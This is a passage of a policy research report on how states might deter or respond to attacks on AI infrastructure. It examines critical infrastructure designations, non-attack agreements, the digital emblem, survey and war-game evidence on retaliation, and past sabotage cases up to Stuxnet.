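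Precision can also prevent mistakes. *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reports that Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defence, defended the new American wording as "stabilizing". The 2022 review raises the reverse concern, that the United States might "unknowingly cross a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold" for an adversary's nuclear use. A government can't avoid a line it doesn't know about, and a data centre's military role is the kind of fact that states keep secret.

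Russia's nuclear doctrine has a precise condition on mass launches, which names drones and a border crossing, both of which outsiders can observe. Yet Medvedev concedes that events have already met some of the doctrine's conditions without a nuclear response. Each such event makes even a precise written condition a poorer guide to what Russia will do.

The case for precision is strongest for AI sites that support nuclear warning or command, because a misunderstanding could do enormous harm and the threat of a grave response is believable. For commercial sites, a government has more reason to be precise about the effects it will not tolerate, such as deaths or a prolonged loss of power, while leaving its response open. A rival would then have some guidance even if it did not know what each building was for.

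### The missing American strategy for AI

Even a clear nuclear doctrine would not deter most attacks on AI companies, because theft and covert sabotage are far too limited to make a nuclear response believable. Deterring them would require sanctions, diplomatic penalties or other lesser measures. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, found no clear US commitments to protect privately owned frontier AI systems or to impose specific consequences for attacks on them.

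The agenda drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen of them scored possible priorities at a workshop, and a national deterrence strategy for AI came first for importance. It was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also took into account how difficult the work was and how much others were already doing. The ranking reflects a small group's judgement and does not show that such a strategy would work.

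The agenda gives two reasons why the gap is dangerous. Adversaries may conclude that attacking AI companies would have few consequences for them. If the US government then responds severely to an attack, it risks escalation without having deterred the attack. A declared policy could reduce both problems if rivals believed it.

It would also have to deal with attribution. The US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, according to the agenda, so officials would mainly need to decide in advance whether to act on evidence they could not publish.

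No US office is currently responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. The agenda suggests that outside researchers start by working out which responses would be proportionate to theft, sabotage, supply-chain attacks and the coercion of AI staff. They would also study the government's legal powers and how rivals might interpret different threats. Officials from the White House, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Defense, Treasury and Commerce would then have to agree on a policy, and agree with AI companies on each side's obligations. An AI company might want government protection but resist rules about where it can build or whom it can serve.

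The United States does not appear to have adopted such a strategy by early December 2026, and no nuclear-armed state appears to have added AI facilities by name to its published conditions for nuclear use. NATO's 2023 statement and the American order on Qatar both refer to "critical infrastructure", which may cover data centres without naming them. That could depend on how each government defines the term.

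## Critical infrastructure status and agreements not to attack

Governments keep lists of critical infrastructure, the facilities they treat as essential, and give the listed facilities legal duties and protections. They made these lists to protect against storms, accidents, criminals and terrorists at least as much as foreign armies. But leaders also use the term "critical infrastructure" when they warn rivals, so a rival might reasonably start with these lists when working out which AI sites are off limits.

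### What the label does

The operator of a designated facility usually has to meet security standards and report serious incidents, and may pay a fine if it doesn't. In return it gets help, such as warnings from intelligence agencies and support in an emergency. Attackers may also face heavier punishment. In 2002 Congress told the U.S. Sentencing Commission to toughen its guidelines for hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

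All of this is domestic law, and no treaty protects a building from attack because its own government calls it critical. In wartime, an enemy may lawfully bomb a designated power station if it is a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The Geneva Conventions protect hospitals whether or not a government has listed them, and a 1977 protocol, which the United States and Iran have not ratified, gives special protection to dams and nuclear power stations. Data centres and chip fabs have only the protection that all civilian buildings have.

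Designating AI infrastructure as critical does not commit the government to retaliate if it is attacked. The designation may determine which agency responds, but the president or prime minister still has to decide whether to call the attack sabotage or an armed attack.

### Where data centres and chip fabs fall

| Jurisdiction | Data centres | Chip fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Named as critical since September 2024 | No category of their own |
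| United States | Usually placed in the information technology sector | Between information technology and manufacturing |
| European Union | Digital infrastructure | Electronics manufacturing |
| China | Critical if a regulator selects their systems | The same |
| Taiwan | No category of their own | Inside science and industrial parks, a listed sector |
| United Arab Emirates | Within information and communications technology | No large fabs |

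Britain has given data centres the clearest status. The UK government announced on 12 September 2024 that they would join energy and water systems as critical national infrastructure, and promised support in critical incidents. Martin Cook writes in *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK* that this was the first new designation since 2015. He describes the category as infrastructure whose loss could do major harm to essential services, national security or the functioning of the state. A data centre that holds hospital records fits that description better than one that only trains a new model.

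The announcement imposed no legal duties. Ministers proposed them in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill covered most data centres of 1 megawatt or more, required operators to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours, and allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

**The United States** has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, none of them specific to data centres or chip fabs. The information technology sector covers hardware makers as well as online services, so it can include chip companies. The critical manufacturing sector mainly covers metals, machinery, electrical equipment and vehicles.

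At a House hearing in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles complained that nobody could clearly say which federal agency would lead the response to an attack on a data centre. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that one witness, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, suggested a single new sector for data centres and cloud providers. Another witness, who runs the technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, said that data centres were already part of the discussions. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* counts the United States among the places whose rules already treat data centres as critical or essential, but this is true only in the looser sense that they are already part of those discussions.

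In March 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework that let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence, and told agencies to hand most of the work to the states. This angered experts and infrastructure operators, according to Geller (2026) in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*. The Department of Homeland Security brought forward a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* explains that ANCHOR-CI lets the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) add individual companies to existing sectors. An AI company could therefore gain critical infrastructure status without the president creating a sector for AI.

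The rule that would create a general duty to report cyberattacks is also unfinished. Congress ordered it in 2022, but in February 2026 officials were still arranging meetings to hear comments on the draft.

Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026 added to calls for a separate critical infrastructure sector for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* would include data centres, model weights and chip fabs in that sector. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that data centres and communications networks are "probably critical", but that AI itself is something they produce, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. On this narrower view, an attacker who secretly ruined a training run but left the data centre working might not have damaged critical infrastructure.

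**The European Union** has two directives on protecting critical infrastructure, both adopted in 2022, which member states must write into national law. One of them, NIS2, covers cybersecurity. It requires large data centre and cloud providers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a serious breach of the rules. Chip makers face lighter supervision and lower maximum fines.

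The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with physical threats, including sabotage, and gave governments until July 2026 to identify the operators it covers. It lists digital infrastructure but exempts it from most of its duties, because NIS2 already requires operators to protect their equipment from physical harm. NIS2's data centre rules exclude sites that a company runs only for its own use. An AI developer that trained models on its own campus and sold no computing to others might fall outside those rules, though other parts of NIS2 could still apply.

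**China** brought in rules in September 2021 on "critical information infrastructure", which covers important networks and computer systems in fields such as telecommunications, energy, finance and the defence industry. The regulator for each industry decides which systems qualify and tells the operator and the Ministry of Public Security, but there is no public list. Operators must vet key staff, test their security every year and report major incidents. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the ministry freeze the assets of foreigners who attack this infrastructure and cause serious harm. Few domestic laws specify the penalty for a foreign attacker so directly, and this financial sanction is far less severe than the use of force.

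Taiwan comes closest to designating chip fabs, because it designates science parks, and TSMC's most advanced factories are in them. The United Arab Emirates' 2019 cybersecurity strategy listed nine critical sectors but no buildings, so an Iranian officer could not have learned from it whether a particular Amazon data centre counted as critical infrastructure.

### Power lines and private plants

Electricity grids had protected status long before data centres did. American grid companies must meet security standards, and after gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, regulators required the owners of the most important substations to plan against physical attack. U.S. law also allows the president to declare a grid security emergency if a cyberattack or physical attack seriously affects the grid. The energy secretary can then give orders to the grid's owners, operators and users for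 15 days at a time. In principle, such an order could require a data centre to stop drawing power so that a city could use it.

These powers may not reach the private plants that some AI developers are building beside their data centres. One category in the law, critical electric infrastructure, covers only the bulk-power system, which the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section defines as the facilities needed to run an interconnected network. A gas plant that supplies one campus and never connects to the grid is probably outside it. Another category covers the power supply of sites that the energy secretary has designated as critical to defence, but only if someone other than the site's operator owns and runs the supply. An isolated plant that an AI company built and ran itself would probably fall outside both.

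The White House's executive order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (May 2025) addresses part of this gap. It directs the energy secretary to start designating AI data centres that are located at Energy Department sites, or work with them, as critical defence facilities. It also treats the power plants they need as critical to defence. However, the order applies only as far as existing law allows, and the statute limits designation to sites that could lose power from an outside supplier. A campus that generates all its own electricity might not qualify.

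Blowing up a private power plant would still be a serious crime, and the energy sector on the American list of critical infrastructure sectors is broad enough to include it. But the security standards and emergency powers that cover a public substation might not apply to it. Europe could have a similar gap, because its directive on physical threats covers operators whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service, and a plant that serves one company may not meet that test.

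Regulators are now writing rules for data centres that use the grid, because their sudden disconnection can disrupt it. In July 2024 a fault on a Virginia power line caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to drop off the grid, which pushed voltages to abnormal levels, according to Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*. FERC, the federal energy regulator, responded with *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which gives the body that writes grid standards until 31 December to submit rules. Draft criteria described in Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* would cover sites with a connected load of 20 megawatts or more, and fines can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day.

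The rules are meant to protect the grid from disruption by data centres, not to protect the centres themselves from attack. But a missile that knocked a large campus offline could cause the same sudden loss of demand as the fault in Virginia. Even if the attacker had taken care to avoid the grid, the strike might black out homes, which would give the victim grounds to treat it as more serious.

### Using a domestic list as a red line

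Domestic lists make poor red lines, mainly because officials designed them for something else.

The public American list covers much of the economy, including food, hotels and stadiums. A federal database meant to be more specific grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then required a separate list of the assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the whole country. It had 1,404 entries in May 2021, of which officials put 88 in the top level. A rival could take a list that short seriously, but it is classified.

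The criteria for the shorter list also fit AI sites poorly. Officials judged each asset by the deaths, economic loss, mass evacuation and harm to national security that its loss would likely cause, including how long any evacuation would last. Destroying a remote data centre at night might kill only a few people and force nobody to evacuate, so the site would have to qualify on economic loss or national security alone.

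Companies also have reasons besides deterrence to seek the label, since it brings free services and a closer relationship with the government. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that the space and cloud industries had made similar requests. As more industries receive the label, foreign governments can infer less from it about what Washington would fight over.

Critical infrastructure status has not kept intruders out. Montgomery (2026) told Congress in written testimony that China continues to plant destructive capabilities in American critical infrastructure, most of which has had the status for decades. Designation may still be useful, because operators with better security are harder to attack. But the intrusions suggest that a government that wants a foreign rival to respect its list of critical infrastructure has to talk to the rival about it.

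### The UN norm of 2015

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Under one of them, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

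The norm would forbid a cyberattack that wrecked the transformers supplying a data centre and a nearby town, but it is much less useful against other attacks on AI. It doesn't cover drones or missiles, which the UN Charter already deals with, and planting malware for later use arguably doesn't break it until the malware does damage. Because the norm refers to international obligations, it also forbids little that was not already illegal. If Corn and Jensen are right that a state can sometimes spoil a rival's AI training without breaking any rule, the norm doesn't forbid that either.

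Each government decides for itself which infrastructure is critical, as a UN expert group confirmed in 2021, and does not have to tell anyone. A state could designate its AI laboratories as critical the day after an attack. The attacker would reply that it had no way of knowing their status. This would often be true in China's case, because its designations are secret.

The norm is probably most useful after an attack. Allies that cannot agree whether a cyberattack was a use of force may still agree that it broke a rule the attacker's government had accepted, and impose sanctions on that basis.

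### The list Biden gave Putin

President Biden tried a more direct approach when he met President Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. The month before, a criminal group that US officials believed was based in Russia had attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline. The company had shut down the pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Biden said he had given Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means". They matched the 16 sectors on the public American list. He also said the United States would respond in cyberspace if Russia broke the rule.

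Biden's warning to Putin had some advantages over a domestic designation. Putin heard it in person, so he could not later claim ignorance, and it covered bombs as well as malware. But the list Biden asked Russia to respect included most of the American economy, and he did not say how much damage would count as a violation.

Criminal attacks continued. In early July a Russian-speaking gang called REvil used software from Kaseya to attack as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden telephoned Putin to demand action, and the gang's websites went offline a few days later, for reasons that neither government explained at the time. In September another gang attacked New Cooperative, a grain cooperative in Iowa. Food and agriculture is one of the 16 sectors, and the cooperative told the hackers that it was critical infrastructure. The hackers, who claimed to avoid such targets, answered that it was too small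 to count.

Russia's security service arrested several alleged members of the ransomware group REvil in January 2022, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In January 2024, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas. The security company Mandiant linked the group that claimed the attack to Russian military intelligence. Water was on the list of sectors that Biden had told Putin in 2021 should be off limits to attack. The United States publicly responded by sanctioning two of the group's members.

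It is hard to tell from this record whether the list worked, because Russia is not known to have carried out a major destructive cyberattack inside the United States either before or since 2021. The smaller incidents show that a very broad red line invites minor violations that nobody will punish severely. A warning that covered every American data centre would probably have the same problem the first time someone disrupted a small one.

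### The India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan agreed to protect a much narrower set of targets. On 31 December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. It came into force in 1991, and since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of their installations and their locations every 1 January.

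The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, and each side reportedly left a uranium enrichment plant out of the first exchange. Even so, the exchanges have continued through several crises and a war. The two governments made their 35th consecutive exchange on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they had fired missiles and drones at each other.

The agreement has probably lasted because each side can see what it gains. An attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the shared border, so both governments want to avoid one even during a war. The sites are also few, fixed and fairly easy to identify. The list makes an attack easier to classify as deliberate, because a government that received a site's coordinates in January can hardly claim that it bombed the site by accident.

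Some nuclear facilities covered by agreements not to attack serve both weapons and civilian programmes, so such agreements can include sites with mixed uses. But AI data centres have more varied uses, which can also change much faster. The Pentagon's battlefield networks use the same commercial servers and power supplies as industry, according to FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). RUSI says that the large cloud companies do not disclose their clients or where they host each client's work, and that they can move the work between sites. If two governments exchanged lists of civilian data centres, either could move military work into a protected building the next day. A list of data centres by their actual use would quickly go out of date and would reveal military secrets.

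A list based on size would avoid some of this. Suppose the United States and China promised not to attack any AI campus above 500 megawatts in peacetime. Listing the sites would reveal little, because satellites can already see them. The promise would also have to cover their substations and water supplies, since an attack on either could shut down a data centre, as a former Homeland Security official points out in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. Listing these would help an attacker more, because it would show which of thousands of substations mattered most. The two governments could instead agree to protect everything that supplies a listed campus, without naming the individual facilities.

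Such a promise would be a practical version of the mutual restraint that Mazarr recommends. Governments that made it would also give up the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on, so a government that feared its rival's AI more than an attack on its own would have little reason to sign. The promise would be hard to keep in wartime, because each side would be tempted to destroy data centres that help the other choose targets, and doing so does not spread radiation. An agreement limited to peacetime would still cover the attacks that are hardest to classify, those meant to delay a rival's AI development.

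Like nuclear reactors, the most advanced chip fabs are few in number and cannot be moved. But most of them are in Taiwan, and Beijing would not sign an agreement that treated them as belonging to another country.

### The digital emblem

Since 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross has worked with universities on a digital emblem to mark protected computers, as an alternative to listing them. A pilot can recognise a hospital by the red cross on its roof, but a hacker inside a network sees no such sign. A medical service or Red Cross organisation could attach the digital emblem to its servers, data or internet addresses. Attackers could check for it automatically and without revealing themselves, because a military hacker would not look for it if doing so exposed the operation. States would probably have to amend the Geneva Conventions' protocols, or add a new one, to give the emblem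 full legal standing.

The emblem can mark a single system within a shared data centre. If a hospital and an army both rent computing there, it would show hackers that the hospital's servers are off limits without implying that the whole building is civilian. The ICRC has acknowledged that the emblem would also help criminals find hospitals, which often pay ransoms, so users must be able to remove it quickly.

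A state could not protect an AI training cluster by putting the red cross emblem on it, because the emblem only marks what the law already protects, and the law gives no special protection to AI. Governments would first have to agree that some AI systems deserved such protection, and then stop using those systems for war.

The emblem could still protect some of what AI data centres contain, such as a model that reads hospital scans. A commander who found the emblem on a network would have to take into account that an attack might harm patients. But the emblem would do less to protect the building, because the cloud company might keep the hospital's data in several places. The commander would not necessarily be able to tell from the emblem which building to spare.

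## What surveys and war games show about retaliation

Doctrines and legal positions describe what a government might do after an attack. Researchers study what people would choose by inventing an attack and asking how the victim should respond. In a survey experiment, each person reads or watches one randomly chosen version of the attack, so researchers can change a single detail and see whether it affects the answers. In a war game, small teams play a government for a few hours and write a plan.

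The main studies use hypothetical attacks on railways, other critical infrastructure, soldiers and nuclear command systems. None names a data centre, a chip fab or an AI company as the target. Predictions about retaliation for attacks on AI infrastructure therefore have to rely on studies of other targets, apart from the few tabletop exercises that Abecassis mentions.

### The firebreak between hacking and bombing

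Strategists call a boundary where conflicts tend to stop escalating a "firebreak", after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading. In a study published in full in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether one exists between cyberattacks and physical attacks. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about a cyber, air or nuclear attack on critical US infrastructure, with harm ranging from financial costs to large numbers of deaths.

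Support for retaliation varied with the weapon used even when the number of deaths was the same, according to Kreps and Schneider's summary of their survey on the website Good Authority. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

This suggests that the means of attack matters as well as the damage. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, distinguishes thresholds based on means, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, from thresholds based on effects, such as harm to civilians. A threshold based on means has the advantage Schelling saw in conspicuous limits, because both sides can usually tell a bomb from malware. But Schneider is unsure how far such a threshold protects an attacker. She places cyber operations with purely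 virtual effects low on the escalation ladder, beside sanctions and diplomacy, but gives no fixed place to operations that are violent or aimed at nuclear command.

Americans also seem to judge weapons separately from damage when their own side is attacking. Lauren Sukin of the University of Oxford asked Americans about military strikes that differed in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian casualties. Casualties influenced their answers most, but they still preferred cyberattacks to other weapons when everything else was equal.

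Kreps and Schneider offer several explanations for the gap. A cyberattack is harder to trace and involves no bombs to frighten people, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply might come days later. Respondents may also have been unable to imagine a cyberattack as deadly as the 11 September 2001 attacks because they had never seen one. If that is the main reason, the first such attack could weaken the firebreak.

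The gap is also only 13 percentage points. A president who wanted to bomb a country in response to a deadly cyberattack would start with the support of about two in five Americans. The firebreak makes escalation less popular but would not stop a determined leader, though it may make threats less believable. Marks (2019) reports in *The Cybersecurity 202* that Kreps and Schneider concluded that deterring cyberattacks would require a willingness to escalate that the public seems to lack.

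### Deaths and money

A larger study found that the gap disappears when a cyberattack kills. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues surveyed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel in October 2018. Most watched a realistic television news report about a terrorist attack on a railway. In some versions, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten, while in others the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each outcome had a cyber version and a conventional one. Respondents rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

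Support for retaliation was as high after the lethal cyberattack as after the lethal conventional one. It was about 0.4 points lower after the cyberattack that only stole money. Anger explained a substantial part of that support, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not.

These results are hard to apply to the United States, because the differences came mainly from the British and Israeli samples, and American support for retaliation hardly varied. The reports also described terrorism by an unidentified attacker, and people might respond differently to a foreign government that can hit back.

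The two studies have different results for deadly cyberattacks, and their designs may explain why. One used a train derailment, which kills at once and looks dramatic on television, while Kreps and Schneider's respondents read a text. If so, the firebreak depends partly on how directly and visibly people die, and a slow disaster caused by a power failure might produce less anger than a crash.

One accidental result was that people in the control group, who saw no video, supported retaliation as strongly as those who had watched a deadly attack. A follow-up survey of 737 people found that they had been imagining an attack with many casualties. A government that announced "an attack on a data centre" without details might therefore face more public pressure to retaliate than one that said nobody had been hurt.

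Economic damage has a less consistent effect. Kreps and Das found in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (2017) that American deaths raised support for airstrikes far more than economic harm did. But according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), the political scientists Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans wanted about the same retaliation for billions of dollars of damage as for several deaths. The difference matters because an attack on AI infrastructure could easily cost billions and kill nobody.

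Leal and Musgrave also found that support for harsher responses rose gradually with the harm, with no clear line between severe and less severe attacks. Inkstick's *Ladder theory part II* explains that the type of target, whether a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less than the attack itself. If so, adding data centres to a list of critical infrastructure would do little by itself to change what the public wants after an attack.

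### Attacks that a state can deny

Many attacks on AI infrastructure would be covert, and the victim might take months to name a culprit. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the means and effects of an attack and the certainty and speed of attribution. They found that covertness, a combination of the certainty and timing of attribution, affected support for retaliation more than any other factor. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, but other studies found that deaths made a large difference, so researchers do not yet agree on whether the amount of damage matters.

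When attribution is uncertain, people rely on what they already think of the suspect. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that people give rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. An American who heard that China might have sabotaged a training run would probably need less evidence to believe it than if the suspect were France. *Can you have it both ways* argues that anger strengthens this tendency in victims, who confidently blame a plausible culprit on thin evidence while other countries remain unsure. That could leave a government certain of its case but unable to persuade its allies.

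The experiment in *Denying the Obvious* found that denying an attack helps de-escalate a conflict even when the attacker's identity is fairly clear. Some people believe the denial, which makes it harder for the victim's government to rally support for a response.

The most detailed study of deniable attacks, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia in which four American soldiers and eight civilians were casualties. It was either an armed attack or a cyberattack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Cadets chose from eight responses, from doing nothing to physically attacking a state.

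Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force, or answered an insurgent attack with a strike on the insurgents' state sponsor. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0% after an armed attack. Some of that difference comes from the method, because none of the response options counted as escalation after an armed attack by Iran's own army.

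To allow for this, they compared the answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% expected by chance. The cadets were therefore more likely to escalate after the cyberattack, which was the more deniable of the two.

A third of the cadets crossed the firebreak by answering a cyberattack with physical force, but they usually chose limited attacks. When Iran's army was the attacker, 27% chose a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets given that scenario thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Many cadets said they wanted to deter further attacks without starting a larger war.

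A state that used a criminal gang to damage a data centre might therefore avoid direct retaliation even if everyone suspected its involvement, and the gang would be the more likely target. The comparison is loose, though, because the cadets were responding to casualties in a remote conflict, not to the loss of an expensive building at home.

### Crisis games

War games add discussion, time pressure and a sequence of events, which surveys lack. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano ran crisis simulations and linked surveys, which they described in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). Their main finding, set out in a later book chapter, *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology*, is that players mostly chose cyber options to calm a crisis, as a cyberattack let them respond without using bombs.

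A victim might see the same act as more hostile. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* warns policymakers against relying on cyberattacks to defuse a crisis, because no one has seen them used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied that situation with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American and 56% were senior professionals. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed to rule it. In a second, more serious scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

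The game varied two conditions involving nuclear command, the systems through which leaders control their nuclear forces. The first was whether a team had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. The second was whether the team learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. The table shows how the four resulting groups behaved.

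| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | None |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | None |

Many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to strike first, for fear of losing control of their weapons. None of the teams that had the vulnerability but not the exploit did so. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, since their own deterrent might not work. Teams with the exploit were bolder, and having it encouraged them to plan attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means too. Players trusted the exploit so much that just over 30% of the teams without one still included it in their plans for the second scenario.

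Vulnerability to cyberattack created a different danger, as some teams planned to automate nuclear launch or hand the decision to lower-level commanders. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on nuclear command.

For data centres that support nuclear forces, the result counts somewhat against Acton's fear that a state will use its weapons before it loses control of them. But the vulnerable teams knew only that the neighbour could disable their command system. They did not have to decide what to do after it had stopped working, as a state might after an attack on a data centre carrying nuclear orders. The game also suggests that the attacker may be the more dangerous party if it believes that disabling one system has given it a brief chance to disarm its rival.

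Schneider and her co-authors deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The differences in nuclear use are also based on a handful of teams. There was no live opponent, so no team had to deal with the consequences of its plan, and none of the players risked their lives, their country or their careers. This may have made them bolder than real ministers, but also calmer, since nobody was frightened or exhausted.

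### Experts and the public

Public opinion matters because elected leaders answer to voters. Ryan Shandler, the railway study's lead author, argues in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that voters won't support retaliation for every attack. But leaders have secret intelligence and military advice that survey respondents lack, and they can try to change public opinion.

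Experts are more cautious than the public in some studies but not in others. Kreps and Schneider wrote that American decision-makers in crisis games were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to answer it with military force, while two in five of their survey respondents would have accepted airstrikes after a deadly cyberattack. In Schneider's earlier games at the Naval War College, officers were also wary of using cyber weapons because they feared retaliation. Sukin and Hedgecock, however, cite research showing that cadets and military officers are generally more hawkish than civilians. In the nuclear game, both specialists and students used the exploit.

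Experts and the public agree more about visible force. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, who also saw more visible acts as more intense.

Officials and the public may disagree about how to treat economic damage. In a war game described in War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, players from government and business all said that a cyberattack causing any loss of life was automatically a national security incident, but they debated for some time when economic damage would count. Leal and Musgrave's respondents, by contrast, rated billions of dollars of damage much like several deaths. The public might therefore want a stronger response than officials do after an attack on a data centre that is costly but kills no one.

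Most of the survey evidence comes from Americans, with some from Britons and Israelis. It is a poor guide to how people in China, Russia or the Gulf would respond, and an even poorer guide to how their governments would. Many of the surveys were also done several years ago, before states began to bomb each other's data centres.

### Predictions for the four test cases

Theft of model weights is the attack with the closest real parallel, a Russian spying operation that reached US government agencies and companies through SolarWinds software and came to light in December 2020. In Sukin and Hedgecock's poll of 2,500 Americans, over 57% preferred a non-offensive response, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. Smeltz and Helm's *SolarWinds Hack* also found that Americans preferred sanctions to a retaliatory cyberattack. The public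 would probably treat stolen weights the same way, unless leaders persuaded it that the thief had gained a decisive weapon.

For a ruined training run, the firebreak predicts a mild response. Nobody dies, nothing is physically damaged, and the victim may not find out for months. If the run cost billions, Leal and Musgrave's result about economic damage suggests a stronger response. Even then, the public would most likely demand retaliation in kind, since the respondents preferred cyber responses and supported going further only under some conditions. A government could probably limit its response to sanctions or a cyberattack without much public anger.

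The studies disagree most about the power cut. They mostly predict restraint if the generators start and nobody is hurt. If hospital patients die, Shandler and colleagues' results suggest that people could want retaliation as strongly as after a bombing, while Kreps and Schneider's suggest a somewhat weaker response. The weaker response is a little more likely because the deaths would be indirect and might come hours or days after the attack, unlike those in a train crash. That judgment calls for caution, though, because a third of the cadets were ready to use physical force after a cyberattack with only a dozen casualties.

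The firebreak does not protect a state that fires a missile at a chip fab, because that state has already crossed it. The victim could fire missiles back without being the first to use physical force. But only 55% of Kreps and Schneider's respondents supported airstrikes after a conventional attack that killed thousands of Americans. A missile that hit a fab in Taiwan at night might kill few people and no Americans, so this result suggests American support for airstrikes could be well below half.

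That estimate leaves out the main reason a government might go to war over a fab. No scenario in these experiments described the target as vital to the nation's survival, or described its loss as letting a rival dominate for decades. Supporters of MAIM think leaders may come to see AI that way. People who saw it that way might accept far more retaliation than they would for the deaths alone, and a survey could test this by changing one sentence in the description of the attack.

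## How states answered past sabotage of infrastructure

Since 2010, several governments have had to respond to sabotage of important infrastructure, either in peacetime or away from the main fighting of a war. They had to live with the results of their decisions, unlike people answering a survey. Four well-documented cases involve a uranium plant, an electricity grid, undersea gas pipelines and American utilities. Each resembles something a state might do to AI infrastructure.

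### Iran's broken centrifuges

Stuxnet is the closest parallel to secretly ruining a training run. The malware broke some of the thousands of centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Security researchers found it in 2010, after it had escaped from the plant and spread around the world. The United States and Israel had developed it in a programme code-named Olympic Games, according to a press account reproduced in ICRC's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. President Obama decided to continue the attacks after the escape, partly because his advisers could not tell how much the Iranians knew.

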